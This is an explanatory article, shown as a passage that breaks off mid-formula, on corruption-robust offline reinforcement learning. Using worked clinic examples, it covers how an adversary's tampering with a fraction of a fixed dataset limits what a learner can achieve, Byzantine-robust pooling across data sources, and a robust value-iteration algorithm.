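# Corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning: how much tampered data a learner can tolerate

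## Learning from a fixed dataset that someone has altered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make sequences of decisions that earn as much reward as possible over time. In the best-known cases, such as Go and video games, it learns by trial and error, with millions of attempts if necessary. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm, or learner, cannot experiment and must settle on a way of acting using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. Medicine is a common motivation because, as *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* points out, safety and ethics often confine research on treatment policies to historical records.

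Records can be wrong because staff mistype, sensors fail, or, occasionally, someone deliberately changes an entry. A learner that can still experiment might discover that a treatment works less well than the records suggest, but an offline learner can't collect new data to check. Corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning studies how much performance a learner must lose to such tampering, and which algorithms keep the loss close to that minimum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) believed their paper, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to study the offline problem formally. The earlier work they knew of all concerned learners that keep collecting data.

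### Values and the suboptimality gap

Suppose a clinic sees each patient H times. At each visit the patient is in some state s, such as their blood pressure and kidney function. The doctor takes an action a (a dose), the clinic scores the result with a reward r, and the patient arrives at the next visit in a new state s′. One record is the tuple (s, a, r, s′), and H, the number of decisions in one episode, is called the horizon. The clinic is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the current s and a. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* states that intensive-care data are unlikely to satisfy this assumption fully, since the recorded state may miss earlier treatment or the doctor's judgement.

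A policy π is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Its value function V_h^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from visit h to the last visit, for a patient who is in state s at visit h and whose doctor follows π. The Bellman operator B connects one visit to the next. It takes any function f that puts a value on the next state and returns

(Bf)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + f(s′) ],

which is the expected reward now plus the expected value of what follows. To find the best policy, start at the last visit, choose the best action in each state, apply B to the resulting values to get the visit before, and so on back to the first.

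For example, let H = 2, let patients be either stable or unstable, and let the dose be standard or high. An unstable patient's average reward is 0.3 with the standard dose and 0.5 with the high dose; a stable patient's is 0.9 with the standard dose and 0.6 with the high dose. The best values at the last visit are therefore 0.5 for an unstable patient and 0.9 for a stable one. Suppose a patient who is unstable at the first visit becomes stable by the second with probability 0.5 on the high dose and 0.25 on the standard dose. For this patient, the Bellman operator gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.2 for the high dose and 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.9 for the standard dose, so the best policy starts with the high dose and has value 1.2. A policy that always gives the standard dose has a value of only 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.75.

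The difference, 0.45, is the suboptimality gap of the standard-dose policy for patients who start unstable. In general, for a learned policy π̂ and a comparison policy π̃,

SubOpt(π̂, π̃) = E[ V_1^π̃(s) − V_1^π̂(s) ],

where the expectation runs over patients' starting states. Both values refer to the true clinic, whatever the records look like. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed H. The comparison policy is often the optimal one, but Zhang and colleagues allow any policy in its place, and this freedom matters when the data contain nothing about the optimal policy.

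An offline learner does not know the averages and probabilities inside B, so it has to estimate them from records. Because it works backwards, an error in its estimate for the last visit carries into the target for the visit before.

### From a table to features

With two states and two doses, the learner can keep a table of four entries per visit. A clinic with 500 patient profiles and 20 doses would need 10,000, and few or no records would stand behind most of them. Theory usually handles this with a linear MDP. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define it through a known feature map φ, which turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers with length at most 1, such that

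P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)  and  E[R(s, a)] = φ(s, a) · θ.

The vectors θ and μ(s′) are unknown. The assumption concerns how patients respond to treatment; the policy itself need not be linear in anything. What it buys becomes clear on applying the Bellman operator to an arbitrary f:

(Bf)(s, a) = φ(s, a) · ( θ + Σ f(s′) μ(s′) ),

with the sum over all next states s′. The bracket is a single vector that does not depend on s or a. So however many states there are, the learner has d numbers to estimate at each step, and it can do so by an ordinary linear regression of r + f(s′) on the features.

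The table is the special case d = SA, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Each state-action pair has its own coordinate, and φ(s, a) is 1 in that coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Then θ is the list of mean rewards, μ(s′) is the list of probabilities of arriving in s′ from each pair, and both equations hold automatically. A proof that something is impossible in a table with SA cells therefore also covers linear MDPs of that dimension. Readers who find a statement about d hard to follow can usually make sense of it by thinking of d as the number of cells.

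### Why rarely recorded actions mislead

In a simplified version of the clinic, all patients are of the same kind and visit once, so only the dose matters. Each outcome is scored as good (1) or bad (0). The files cover 1,000 patients on the usual dose and 5 on a rare one.

| Dose | Records | Good outcomes | Average | Penalty | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
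| Rare | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

A learner that chooses the dose with the highest average outcome prescribes the rare dose. But if that dose actually works half the time, the probability that at least four of five patients have good outcomes is 6/32, or nearly one in five. If the files contain twenty such doses with five patients each, the chance that at least one looks this good is 98 per cent. When many actions have few records, the learner therefore tends to choose one whose recorded outcomes were good by luck.

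Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation. The same data determine both the estimation errors and the chosen policy, so the policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. More data of the wrong kind do not fix this. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that for every dataset size of 500 or more, there is a problem where at least ten elevenths of the records, on average, come from the best action, yet choosing the action with the highest average observed reward still lowers expected reward by almost 0.3.

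The remedy is pessimism, which means lowering each estimate in proportion to how uncertain the data leave it. For a choice among |A| actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract

b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where N(a) is the number of records of action a. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, every estimate then lies within its own penalty of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The penalties in the table use δ = 0.05. After subtraction the usual dose wins by a wide margin.

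With 95 per cent probability, the chosen dose's true success rate is at most 2 × 0.047, or about 0.09, below that of the usual dose. This is because the chosen dose's true rate is at least its lowered estimate, which is at least the usual dose's lowered estimate, and that is at most two penalties below the usual dose's true rate. The bound does not depend on the rare dose's huge penalty. However, the learner may miss out if the rare dose really is better. With an average of 0.80, the rare dose would need about 36 records before the learner would pick it.

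Jin, Yang and Wang carry the argument over to many visits. They write ι_h(s, a) for the amount by which the learner's estimate at step h falls short of what the Bellman operator would give. For a learner that always takes the action it rates highest, the suboptimality gap is then at most

−Σ E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ E_π*[ι_h].

The first sum measures how much the learner overrates actions along its own path, and the second measures how much it underrates actions along the path of the optimal policy π*. If the learner subtracts a penalty Γ_h at least as large as the estimation error, ι_h lies between 0 and 2Γ_h everywhere. The first sum then cannot increase the gap, so the gap is at most 2 Σ E_π*[Γ_h], which depends only on uncertainty along the optimal policy's path.

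In a linear MDP, the penalty is β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and β sets the scale. In the tabular case, this reduces to roughly β/√N(s, a), the same form as in the clinic example. The literature calls this quantity a bonus, even though the learner subtracts it, because online reinforcement learning algorithms add the same term to encourage rarely tried actions.

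### How well the data cover what matters

Guarantees for offline learners depend on what the dataset contains, and uniform coverage is one of two common conditions on it. The clean state-action pairs come from a distribution ν, and their features φ have covariance matrix Σ_ν = E_ν[φφᵀ]. Uniform coverage requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ν to be at least some ξ > 0. The data then cover every direction in feature space, including directions that only a bad policy would visit.

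In the tabular case, Σ_ν is diagonal, its entries are the frequencies ν(s, a), and ξ can be no larger than the frequency of the rarest pair. If the frequencies in the two-dose clinic match ν, the rarest pair's frequency is 5/1,005, or about 0.005. With two doses, it can be at most 0.5. More generally, ξ is at most 1/d. The eigenvalues of Σ_ν add up to its trace, E_ν[‖φ‖²], which is at most 1 because feature vectors have length at most 1. The smallest of the d eigenvalues is therefore at most 1/d. So a bound that contains 1/ξ contains a factor of at least d, even if d does not appear explicitly.

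Few real datasets have uniform coverage, since doctors do not hand out bad doses for the sake of completeness. Partial coverage asks only that the data represent one good policy π̃. The measure is the relative condition number,

κ = sup_w ( wᵀΣ̃w / wᵀΣ_νw ),

where Σ̃ is the feature covariance that π̃ itself would produce, and 0/0 counts as 0. It is the worst ratio, over all directions w, between how much π̃ relies on a direction and how much of it the data contain. In a table it becomes

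κ = max over (s, a) of d^π̃(s, a) / ν(s, a),

the largest ratio of policy visits to data frequency, where d^π̃(s, a) is the share of visits at which π̃ would meet that pair. For the policy "always give the usual dose", κ is 1,005/1,000, barely above 1. For "always give the rare dose" it is 1,005/5 = 201, and for a dose that nobody ever prescribed it is infinite. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the same ratio and point out that it equals 1 when the dataset consists of an expert's own decisions, the situation in which plain imitation works.

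Uniform coverage is the stronger condition. It implies κ ≤ 1/ξ for every policy, because wᵀΣ̃w is at most ‖w‖² and wᵀΣ_νw is at least ξ‖w‖². The converse is false, since a dataset can cover one policy almost perfectly and still have ξ = 0.

### What the adversary sees and may change

The discussion so far has assumed that the records are accurate. Pessimism deals with scarce data, but false data are a separate problem. The sepsis study used a pessimistic method, conservative Q-learning, and notes in its limitations that the method reduces overestimation of poorly supported actions but cannot remove measurement error.

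Zhang and colleagues model the tampering as ε-contamination. Someone first collects a clean dataset of N tuples (s, a, r, s′), drawing the state-action pairs from a distribution ν and the rewards and next states from the true environment. An adversary then inspects all N tuples and replaces any εN of them with arbitrary ones. The adversary may invent every component of a replacement, including the patient's state, the dose, the next state, and the reward, which can be any real number. The adversary may also know the true environment, which the learner does not. The learner receives the resulting N tuples without being told which ones were altered.

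Changing ten records is enough to reverse the pessimistic choice in the clinic example. An adversary who can alter ε = 1 per cent of the 1,005 records rewrites ten good outcomes on the usual dose as good outcomes on the rare dose. The rare dose now has 14 good outcomes in 15, an average of 0.933, and a penalty of 0.382, which gives a lowered estimate of 0.551. The usual dose has 590 good outcomes in 990 and a lowered estimate of 0.549, so the learner switches to the rare dose. The rewriting raised the rare dose's average and also shrank its penalty by making the dose look less rare.

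An adversary who can change only rewards has fewer options, because states and actions stay as they were. If outcomes must also remain 0 or 1, the same ten changes would not alter the learner's choice in this clinic. The rare dose still has five records and a penalty of 0.66, so even a perfect average gives it a score of only 0.34. The adversary would have to change more than two hundred outcomes to bring the usual dose below that. If rewards had no size limit, one extreme value would be enough to change the choice.

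Adversaries also differ in what they know. The adversary that Zhang and colleagues define is adaptive, meaning that it sees the actual sample before choosing its changes. An oblivious adversary must commit before the sample is drawn, knowing only the distribution. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that any algorithm that copes with an oblivious adversary copes almost equally well with an adaptive one if it is run on a random subsample of a larger dataset. The size of the larger dataset need only be polynomial in the original sample size and in the logarithm of the number of possible records. Some increase is unavoidable, and on infinite domains later work found a task that is solvable against one kind of oblivious adversary but not against its adaptive counterpart. For a tabular problem whose rewards take finitely many values,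 the theorem suggests that hiding the data from the adversary gains little once data are plentiful.

Papers also measure corruption in different units. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025), the adversary can alter up to εN whole trajectories, where a trajectory is one patient's complete course of H visits. At the same ε, an adversary who could choose individual visits instead could affect up to H times as many patients. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, 2023) replaces the count with a cumulative corruption ζ, the total size of the errors over all episodes and steps. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends ε-corruption to data about human preferences.

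The adversary here alters the dataset once, before training, and the resulting policy then treats real patients in a clinic that the adversary does not disturb. A separate line of research studies attacks on a policy that has already been trained. These attacks disturb what the policy observes when it makes a decision, as when stickers on a traffic sign cause a driving system to misread it.

### The error that more data cannot remove

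Peter Huber introduced the idea of an ε fraction of bad data in robust statistics in the 1960s. In his model, each observation comes from the mixture (1 − ε)X + εQ, where X is the distribution of interest and Q is any distribution the adversary chooses. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) ranks this adversary as weaker than both the oblivious and the adaptive ones, because it must draw the bad points independently. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) call it strong contamination when the adversary inspects a sample of n points, removes up to εn of them and substitutes others. Zhang and colleagues apply this strong contamination model to offline reinforcement learning, although the published version of their paper (2022) labels it "Huber's contamination model".

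Even Huber's weaker adversary causes an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose a tenth of the records for a dose are false, and 50.5 per cent of all its records show a good outcome. The dose might work 45 per cent of the time, with every false record showing a success, since 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505. It might also work 56.1 per cent of the time, with every false record showing a failure, since 0.9 × 0.561 ≈ 0.505. Ten million more records would make the 50.5 per cent estimate more precise but would not help the learner tell which of the two rates is correct.

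Diakonikolas and Kane put this irreducible error at order ε, in any dimension, for estimating the mean of a Gaussian whose variance is known and equal in every direction. The error rises to order √ε if we assume only that the distribution has bounded variance. Offline learning is harder than estimating one mean because the learner must compare many actions, errors can build up over H steps, and the data may contain very few examples of some actions.

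That gives the question its formal shape. Let D̃ be the clean dataset, M the true environment, f the adversary's strategy for altering the data, and L the learner's algorithm. With unlimited data, the smallest gap that any algorithm can guarantee against the worst environment and the worst adversary is

lim (N → ∞) min over L, max over M and f, of SubOpt( L(f(M, D̃)), π̃ ).

Without corruption, this limit is zero under either form of coverage. When ε > 0, the question is how the limit grows with ε and how much the dimension d, the horizon H and the data coverage (ξ or κ) multiply it.

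## Two limits that no algorithm can beat

Zhang and colleagues prove two limits on what a learner can achieve. Both proofs compare two clinics that have different best treatments but can give the learner the same dataset, because the adversary has tampered with the data from one of them. The learner must then choose the same policy for both clinics, and no policy is good in both. One proof shows that the gap is at least of order dHε, even if the learner knows ε and the data cover everything. The other shows that when the data cover only part of the problem, a learner that does well on clean data can do very badly on corrupted data unless it knows which kind it has.

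### The whole budget on one dose

Suppose that all patients are alike and visit once, and that the clinic has 20 doses. Then H = 1 and d = SA = 20. The dataset has 10,000 records and ε is 1 per cent, so the adversary may alter 100 of them. The doses have 500 records each on average, so at least one dose has 500 or fewer. Call it the rare dose, and call one of the others dose A. The true rates of good outcomes are:

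| | Dose A | Rare dose | Other 18 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinic 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

In Clinic 1 the adversary does nothing, and all 500 records of the rare dose show a bad outcome. In Clinic 2 about 100 of the 500 records show a good outcome until the adversary changes them to bad. The learner sees 500 bad outcomes in both cases. It loses 0.1 per patient in Clinic 2 if it prescribes dose A, because the rare dose is better there, and 0.1 per patient in Clinic 1 if it prescribes the rare dose.

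The learner could also hedge by giving the rare dose to a share q of patients. The loss is then 0.1q in Clinic 1 and 0.1(1 − q) in Clinic 2, and the larger of the two is never below 0.05. In general, the rarest of SA state-action pairs has at most N/(SA) records, so changing εN records can move its mean reward by SAε. Committing to either option risks a loss of SAε/2, and any policy risks at least SAε/4. These losses don't depend on N. With a million records, the rare dose would have up to 50,000 and the adversary could alter 10,000, which is still one in five.

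Clinic 2 will sometimes, by chance, produce more good outcomes than the adversary can erase. Zhang and colleagues put the probability that the rare dose has no more records than expected at 1/2 or more. When that happens, the probability that the budget covers its good outcomes is also at least 1/2, so the deception works at least a quarter of the time. That figure is low only because they set the rates at the limit of what the adversary's budget can cover. If the rare dose worked 16 per cent of the time and dose A 8 per cent, the adversary would have about 80 good outcomes to erase, its budget of 100 would be enough about 99 times in 100, and a wrong choice would still lower the probability of a good outcome by 0.08.

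The bound's dependence on the horizon H comes from a tree of states. A patient starts at the top, half of the actions in each state lead downwards, and a patient who reaches the bottom stays there. The proof requires S to be at most (A/2)^(H/2), so that reaching the bottom takes at most about half of the episode. With five states, four actions and ten visits, SA is again 20 and the patient can be at the bottom by the third visit. If the two competing state-action pairs are both at the bottom, choosing the wrong one loses 0.1 in reward on each of eight visits, or 0.8 in total. The loss therefore grows in proportion to H, which makes the bound of order SAHε, or dHε.

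### Why the dimension matters here

The irreducible error in robust mean estimation has no factor of d, because every record bears on the same mean and corrupting 1 per cent of the records corrupts 1 per cent of the evidence. The offline learner must estimate 20 separate means from one pool of records, and the adversary can concentrate all its bad records on one of them. For the rare dose, 100 bad records out of 500 is a contamination rate of 20 per cent, or dε. Zhang and colleagues call this a multi-task learning effect.

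Tampering would do little harm to a learner that only had to predict outcomes for patients like those in the files, because an error of 0.2 on 5 per cent of the records averages out to 0.01, which is ε. But a policy can give a rare dose to everybody, and then an error about that dose affects every patient.

The adversary only has to change some rewards from one to zero. It leaves the patient, the dose and the next state alone, so a check for impossible values would find nothing. Pessimism doesn't help here, because the adversary is hiding the merits of a rare dose, and a penalty only makes the learner less likely to try it. In the earlier two-dose clinic, pessimism helped because it kept the adversary from promoting the rare dose. The adversary only needs to know which dose the clinic prescribes least often, so the bound holds even if the records are kept secret.

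The theorem holds even if the learner designs the data collection by choosing the distribution ν, provided it does so before knowing anything about the true environment. The best design gives every dose exactly one twentieth of the records. Any other design leaves some dose with a smaller share, and the adversary can attack that dose by tampering with fewer records.

Once d reaches 1/ε, the rarest pair has no more records than the adversary can alter. This happens with 100 pairs at ε = 1 per cent, and with 1,000 at 0.1 per cent. The adversary can then rewrite all the data about one action, and the guaranteed loss is a constant fraction of H. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is "fundamentally impossible" in such high-dimensional problems.

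This limit describes the worst case, which requires that decisions can steer patients to the attacked state. Suppose instead that the clinic's 500 patient profiles are equally common, arrive at random and do not depend on treatment. With 20 doses, altering one record in 10,000 is still enough to rewrite all the evidence on one dose for one profile, but the resulting mistake harms only one patient in 500. The average loss from this attack is about Aε/2, or 0.001, instead of SAε/2, or 0.5. The proof also assumes that the profile-dose pairs are unrelated, so records of one dose carry no information about another. A problem in which the pairs are related may be easier.

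### When the learner does not know whether the data are clean

The dHε bound goes to zero as ε does, so it is not alarming for a small problem with few bad records. The other result, which concerns partial coverage, is harsher in this respect, and it holds even in a problem with only two actions and one decision.

Suppose that action 1 makes up p = 5 per cent of 10,000 records and action 2 makes up the rest. The recorded success rates are 70 per cent for action 1 and 50 per cent for action 2. If the data are clean, action 1 succeeds 70 per cent of the time and is the better choice. But if the adversary could alter ε = 2 per cent of the records, or 200, action 1's true success rate might be only 30 per cent. It would have had about 150 successes in 500 records, and the adversary would have changed 200 failures into successes to make 350.

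To confirm that the budget is enough, Zhang and colleagues match the two cases record by record. The actions and all outcomes of action 2 are the same in both. For action 1, they use a single random number to generate each record's outcome in both cases, so that the two outcomes differ with probability ε/p, here 0.4. On average, 500 such records contain 200 differences, exactly the number the adversary is allowed to change, and with probability at least 1/4 it can reproduce the clean dataset.

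If the learner's gap on clean data must go to zero as the dataset grows, the learner has to choose action 1 when a large dataset has these averages, because the data may well be clean. If the data are not clean, this choice loses 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. In general, the loss is ε/(2p), which grows as action 1 becomes rarer. At p = ε, every record of action 1 shows a success, which could happen whether the action always works or never works. The learner must still choose action 1, and may lose 1/2.

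This holds for every ε up to one half. In a dataset of a million records, an adversary who can corrupt 0.01 per cent of them needs only an action that appears in 100 records. The learner picks the wrong action even though it has almost perfect data on the right one. When the data are corrupted, the best policy is action 2, which fills nearly all of the dataset, so its relative condition number κ is 1/(1 − p), barely above 1.

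The theorem holds even if the learner knows ε. The learner may know, for example, that the adversary, if there is one, altered exactly 2 per cent of the data, but it does not know whether there is an adversary.

An upper bound on ε still lets the learner decide which mistake to avoid. If the bound is 2 per cent, tampering may have raised action 1's average by 0.4 and action 2's by about 0.02. Subtracting these amounts leaves 0.30 and 0.48, so the learner chooses action 2. This choice is safe if the data are corrupted, but if they are clean, it loses 0.2 per decision, and more data will not change the choice. The pessimistic version of robust value iteration, the algorithm that comes close to these limits, takes ε as an input for this reason. Somebody has to supply the number, and setting it too high can also reduce the learner's reward.

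Uniform coverage avoids the dilemma differently, by limiting the loss from mistaking one case for the other. In this example ξ equals p, the share of the rarer action. If ξ stays at 5 per cent while ε falls to 0.1 per cent, the learner still cannot tell the two cases apart, but the loss in the construction is only ε/(2ξ) = 0.01. Under uniform coverage, Zhang and colleagues have an algorithm that needs to know neither ε nor ξ, provided its regression routine does not need them either.

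The proof also assumes that the adversary could have altered any record. A few records that it could not have touched would be enough to tell the two cases apart. If the success rate of action 1 is either 0.3 or 0.7, the majority outcome among 15 trusted records of that action points to the wrong rate only about 5 per cent of the time. In the extreme example, where the action works always or never, one trusted record is enough. The trusted records must be of the rare action, though. A random audit would have to check about 300 records to find 15 of an action that makes up 5 per cent of the data, so it makes sense to start with records of the action that the learner is about to choose.

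### Learners that can test an action again

A learner that can still experiment would have little trouble with the two-action example, because it could collect the coverage that the fixed dataset lacks. If it gave each action to half of 10,000 patients, 200 altered outcomes would move the average outcome of action 1 by at most 200/5,000 = 0.04, far too little to make 0.3 look like 0.7.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the offline problem is strictly harder than the online one. The best lower bound they knew for online learning was of order Hε, without the factor d. Their earlier online algorithm could also come within order √(κε) of a good policy without knowing ε, if it was given an exploration policy with adequate coverage. Without such a policy, the best method at the time tolerated corruption in only about √T of T episodes, though it did not need to know the amount.

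Later work shows that the comparison depends on what the online adversary can see. Most of this work measures regret, the total reward the learner loses over T rounds compared with always making the best choice, and uses C for the total size of the adversary's changes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the adversary alters them in a fraction ε of the rounds, C is at most εT, so a regret of order C means an average loss of order ε per round.

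Suppose first that in each round the adversary must commit to its changes before the learner acts. For tabular decision processes, *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives a method with regret of order √T + C that doesn't need to know C, even if the adversary changes transitions as well as rewards. In each round the method runs one of several base algorithms, each tuned to a different guess at C, and aims to do about as well as the best of them. An offline learner cannot do this because it never sees how a policy performs.

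The result guarantees online learners an average loss that vanishes on clean data and is proportional to ε on corrupted data. This kind of guarantee is impossible offline under partial coverage. The result does not show that online learners avoid a dependence on the dimension, because the expression √T + C leaves out other factors. In the tabular base algorithm that Wei and colleagues use, the corruption term has a factor of SA.

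An adversary that sees the learner's action before changing the reward is much stronger than one that must commit in advance. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple attack on a learner that repeatedly picks one of K actions. Whenever the learner picks the best action, the adversary reports a reward below the average of the second best. The learner soon learns to avoid the best action, so the adversary needs almost no further corruption. An adversary that commits in advance doesn't know when the learner will pick the best action, so it must corrupt that action's reward in every round.

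The table gives the average loss per round that corruption causes when the learner knows C. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Online problem | Adversary commits before the action | Adversary sees the action first |
|---|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | ε | Kε |
| Rewards linear in d features | √d · ε | dε |

The figures for unrelated actions come from Wang and colleagues. For linear rewards, He, Zhou and colleagues found an algorithm that matches an existing lower bound against the stronger adversary (*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, 2022). Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues resolved the case of the weaker adversary (*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, 2024). They also proved that no deterministic algorithm can reach the √d rate, because the adversary can predict such an algorithm's next action and so gains nothing from seeing it.

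The right-hand column closely resembles the offline bound. With a single state, SAε equals Kε. The factor d is therefore not unique to fixed datasets, since it also appears online when the adversary can wait to see which action is worth attacking.

A similar dilemma appears online. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) showed that if a learner has near-optimal regret on clean data, corruption can force its regret to order T once an unknown C reaches order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Later work by He and colleagues extended this to d dimensions and to other learners. If a learner's regret on clean data is at most R, an adversary that sees its actions can force regret proportional to T once C reaches order R/d. The best possible R is about d√T, which again gives a threshold of about √T. In a million rounds, that is on the order of a thousand completely altered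 rewards, or 0.1 per cent. A learner can raise the threshold by accepting a larger R, but as long as its average regret on clean data goes to zero, corruption of any fixed fraction ε of the rounds will exceed the threshold when T is large enough.

So the claim that offline learning is strictly harder needs a qualification. If the goal is to lose little during learning, and the adversary sees each action, online learners cannot adapt to an unknown amount of corruption either. Offline learning is still harder if the goal is a good policy at the end. An online learner can give each of K actions an equal share of the rounds, accept the losses during learning, and finish with a policy whose loss is of order Kε without knowing ε. An offline learner whose dataset contains few records of an action cannot collect more.

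### When the corruption comes from a few sources

In both offline proofs, the adversary may tamper with records anywhere in the dataset. Often, though, the bad data comes from particular sources, such as a hospital with a broken system or a dishonest data supplier. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies this case with m sources, a fraction α of which may send anything they like and may collude. Computer scientists call such sources Byzantine, after a 1982 paper about generals who have traitors among them. The learner knows which source each record came from but not which sources are bad.

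For each state-action pair, the algorithm calculates every hospital's average and a confidence interval around it. It then keeps the largest group of hospitals whose intervals all have a point in common. Finally, it averages over this group, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, up to a cap. The cap is the record count of the (2αm + 1)-th largest hospital, and it stops a bad hospital from dominating the average by inventing thousands of records. The remaining steps are ordinary pessimistic value iteration, with a penalty based on the error of these averages.

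Suppose that 20 hospitals have 500 records each, that 25 of each hospital's records concern action 1, and that action 1 truly succeeds 30 per cent of the time. An adversary free to alter any 10 per cent of the pooled records could rewrite all 500 records of action 1. An adversary confined to two hospitals controls only 50 of those 500, and even if it changes all 50 to successes, the average success rate across all hospitals rises only to about 37 per cent.

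More data then reduce the error further, which they could not do in the earlier examples. As the honest hospitals collect records, their intervals narrow around 0.3, and a bad hospital has to report something close to 0.3 or drop out of the group. With n records of a pair from each hospital, the error of the estimate is of order

(σ/√n) · (1/√m + α√(log m)),

where σ measures the noise in a single record. The whole expression goes to zero as n grows, including the part with α.

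For the offline problem, Chen and colleagues prove that the suboptimality gap also vanishes as the honest sources add data, apart from one term. That term is proportional to the chance that the comparison policy meets a state-action pair that fewer than 2αm + 1 honest sources have recorded. The theorem requires α to be below 1/3, and the algorithm takes α as an input. Not knowing α exactly is a smaller problem than not knowing ε, because a bad source may happen to behave honestly, so the guarantee still holds if the learner sets α too high. Doing so slows learning and raises the number of sources required, but it causes no permanent loss on pairs that enough sources cover.

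Source labels therefore remove the permanent error only for actions that many sources have tried. With 20 hospitals and α = 0.1, the algorithm needs records of a treatment from at least five hospitals. With fewer, it sets the estimate to zero and applies the largest possible penalty. A treatment used by only one hospital is like the rare action in the two-action example, because that hospital may have invented all of its results.

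A few very large honest sources do not help much either. Suppose two of the 18 honest hospitals have a million records each on some treatment and the other 16 have ten each. The two bad hospitals can also claim a million records each. If one large pair reports a success rate of 50 per cent and the other 54 per cent, the learner must choose between them using only the 160 records from the small hospitals, which are too few to detect a four-point difference. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of this order.

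These results depend on most sources being entirely clean. If staff at every hospital mistype 1 per cent of entries, every source counts as bad and the guarantee no longer applies.

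## Robust value iteration with full and with partial coverage

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), that comes close to their lower bound of order dHε. Like other forms of value iteration, it works backwards from the last visit, but its regression routine tolerates false records. If the data cover only part of the problem, it also subtracts a bonus that allows for both tampering and scarce data.

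### From the last visit to the first

The algorithm takes N records, the regression routine, and a nonnegative bonus Γ_h(s, a) for each step h and state-action pair (s, a). It runs as follows.

1. Split the records at random into H subsets, D_1 to D_H, with N/H records each.
2. Set V̂_{H+1}(s) = 0 for every state s, because no reward follows the last visit.
3. Starting with h = H, give every record in D_h the target y = r + V̂_{h+1}(s′). Run the regression routine on the pairs (φ(s, a), y) to obtain a weight vector ŵ_h.
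4. Set Q̂_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · ŵ_h − Γ_h(s, a). Raise the result to 0 if it is negative, and lower it to H − h + 1 if it is larger than that.
5. In each state, let the policy π̂_h take the action with the largest Q̂_h, and let V̂_h(s) be that largest value. Lower h by one and return to line 3, stopping after h = 1.

In the two-visit clinic with stable and unstable patients, the regression averages the targets in each cell of the table. At the last visit the targets are just the rewards, and with enough clean records the algorithm finds V̂_2 = 0.5 for unstable patients and 0.9 for stable ones. At the first visit, an unstable patient on the high dose earns 0.5 on average. Adding V̂_2 gives a target of about 1.4 if the patient becomes stable and 1.0 otherwise. Each happens half the time, so the average is 1.2, the value the Bellman operator gave. An adversary can distort a target by writing a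 false reward. It can also write "unstable" where the patient became stable, which lowers the target by 0.4.

Line 4 keeps every value between 0 and H − h + 1, the range possible in the true clinic, where H − h + 1 visits remain and mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. An absurd estimate at one visit therefore cannot pass a value outside this range back to the previous visit.

The data can be split at random across steps because rewards and transitions follow the same rule at every step, so any record can be used for any step. The split is meant to keep V̂_{h+1}, which comes from D_{h+1}, independent of the chance variation in D_h. Without it, a proof has to cover every value function the algorithm might have produced, which usually loosens the bound by a factor of √d. However, the split leaves only N/H records for each regression, and Zhang and colleagues consider it unnecessary in practice.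 It also gives full independence only against an oblivious adversary. An adaptive adversary reads the whole dataset first, so the false records that end up in D_{h+1} can depend on genuine ones in D_h.

### What the regression routine must achieve

Zhang and colleagues do not build the regression routine. They assume that one exists, call it an oracle, and list what it has to guarantee. Suppose that the clean data follow y = x · w* + noise, where x has length at most 1 and the noise has mean zero, standard deviation γ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. An adversary then alters a fraction ε of n pairs (x, y). Up to constants and logarithms, the oracle's estimate ŵ must satisfy two conditions:

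- **Weights:** ‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ γ · poly(d)/(ξ√n) + γε/ξ, provided that coverage is uniform with constant ξ.
- **Predictions:** E_ν[ (x · (ŵ − w*))² ] ≤ γ² · poly(d)/n + γ²ε, whatever the coverage.

Here poly(d) stands for some polynomial in d. The terms with n shrink as data accumulate, while the terms with ε remain.

A short calculation shows where γε/ξ comes from. Suppose that the adversary alters only rewards and next states, that all targets stay between 0 and H, and that the routine is ordinary least squares. With plenty of data, the false targets move the estimate by about

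Σ_ν⁻¹ · (φ_1Δ_1 + … + φ_nΔ_n)/n,

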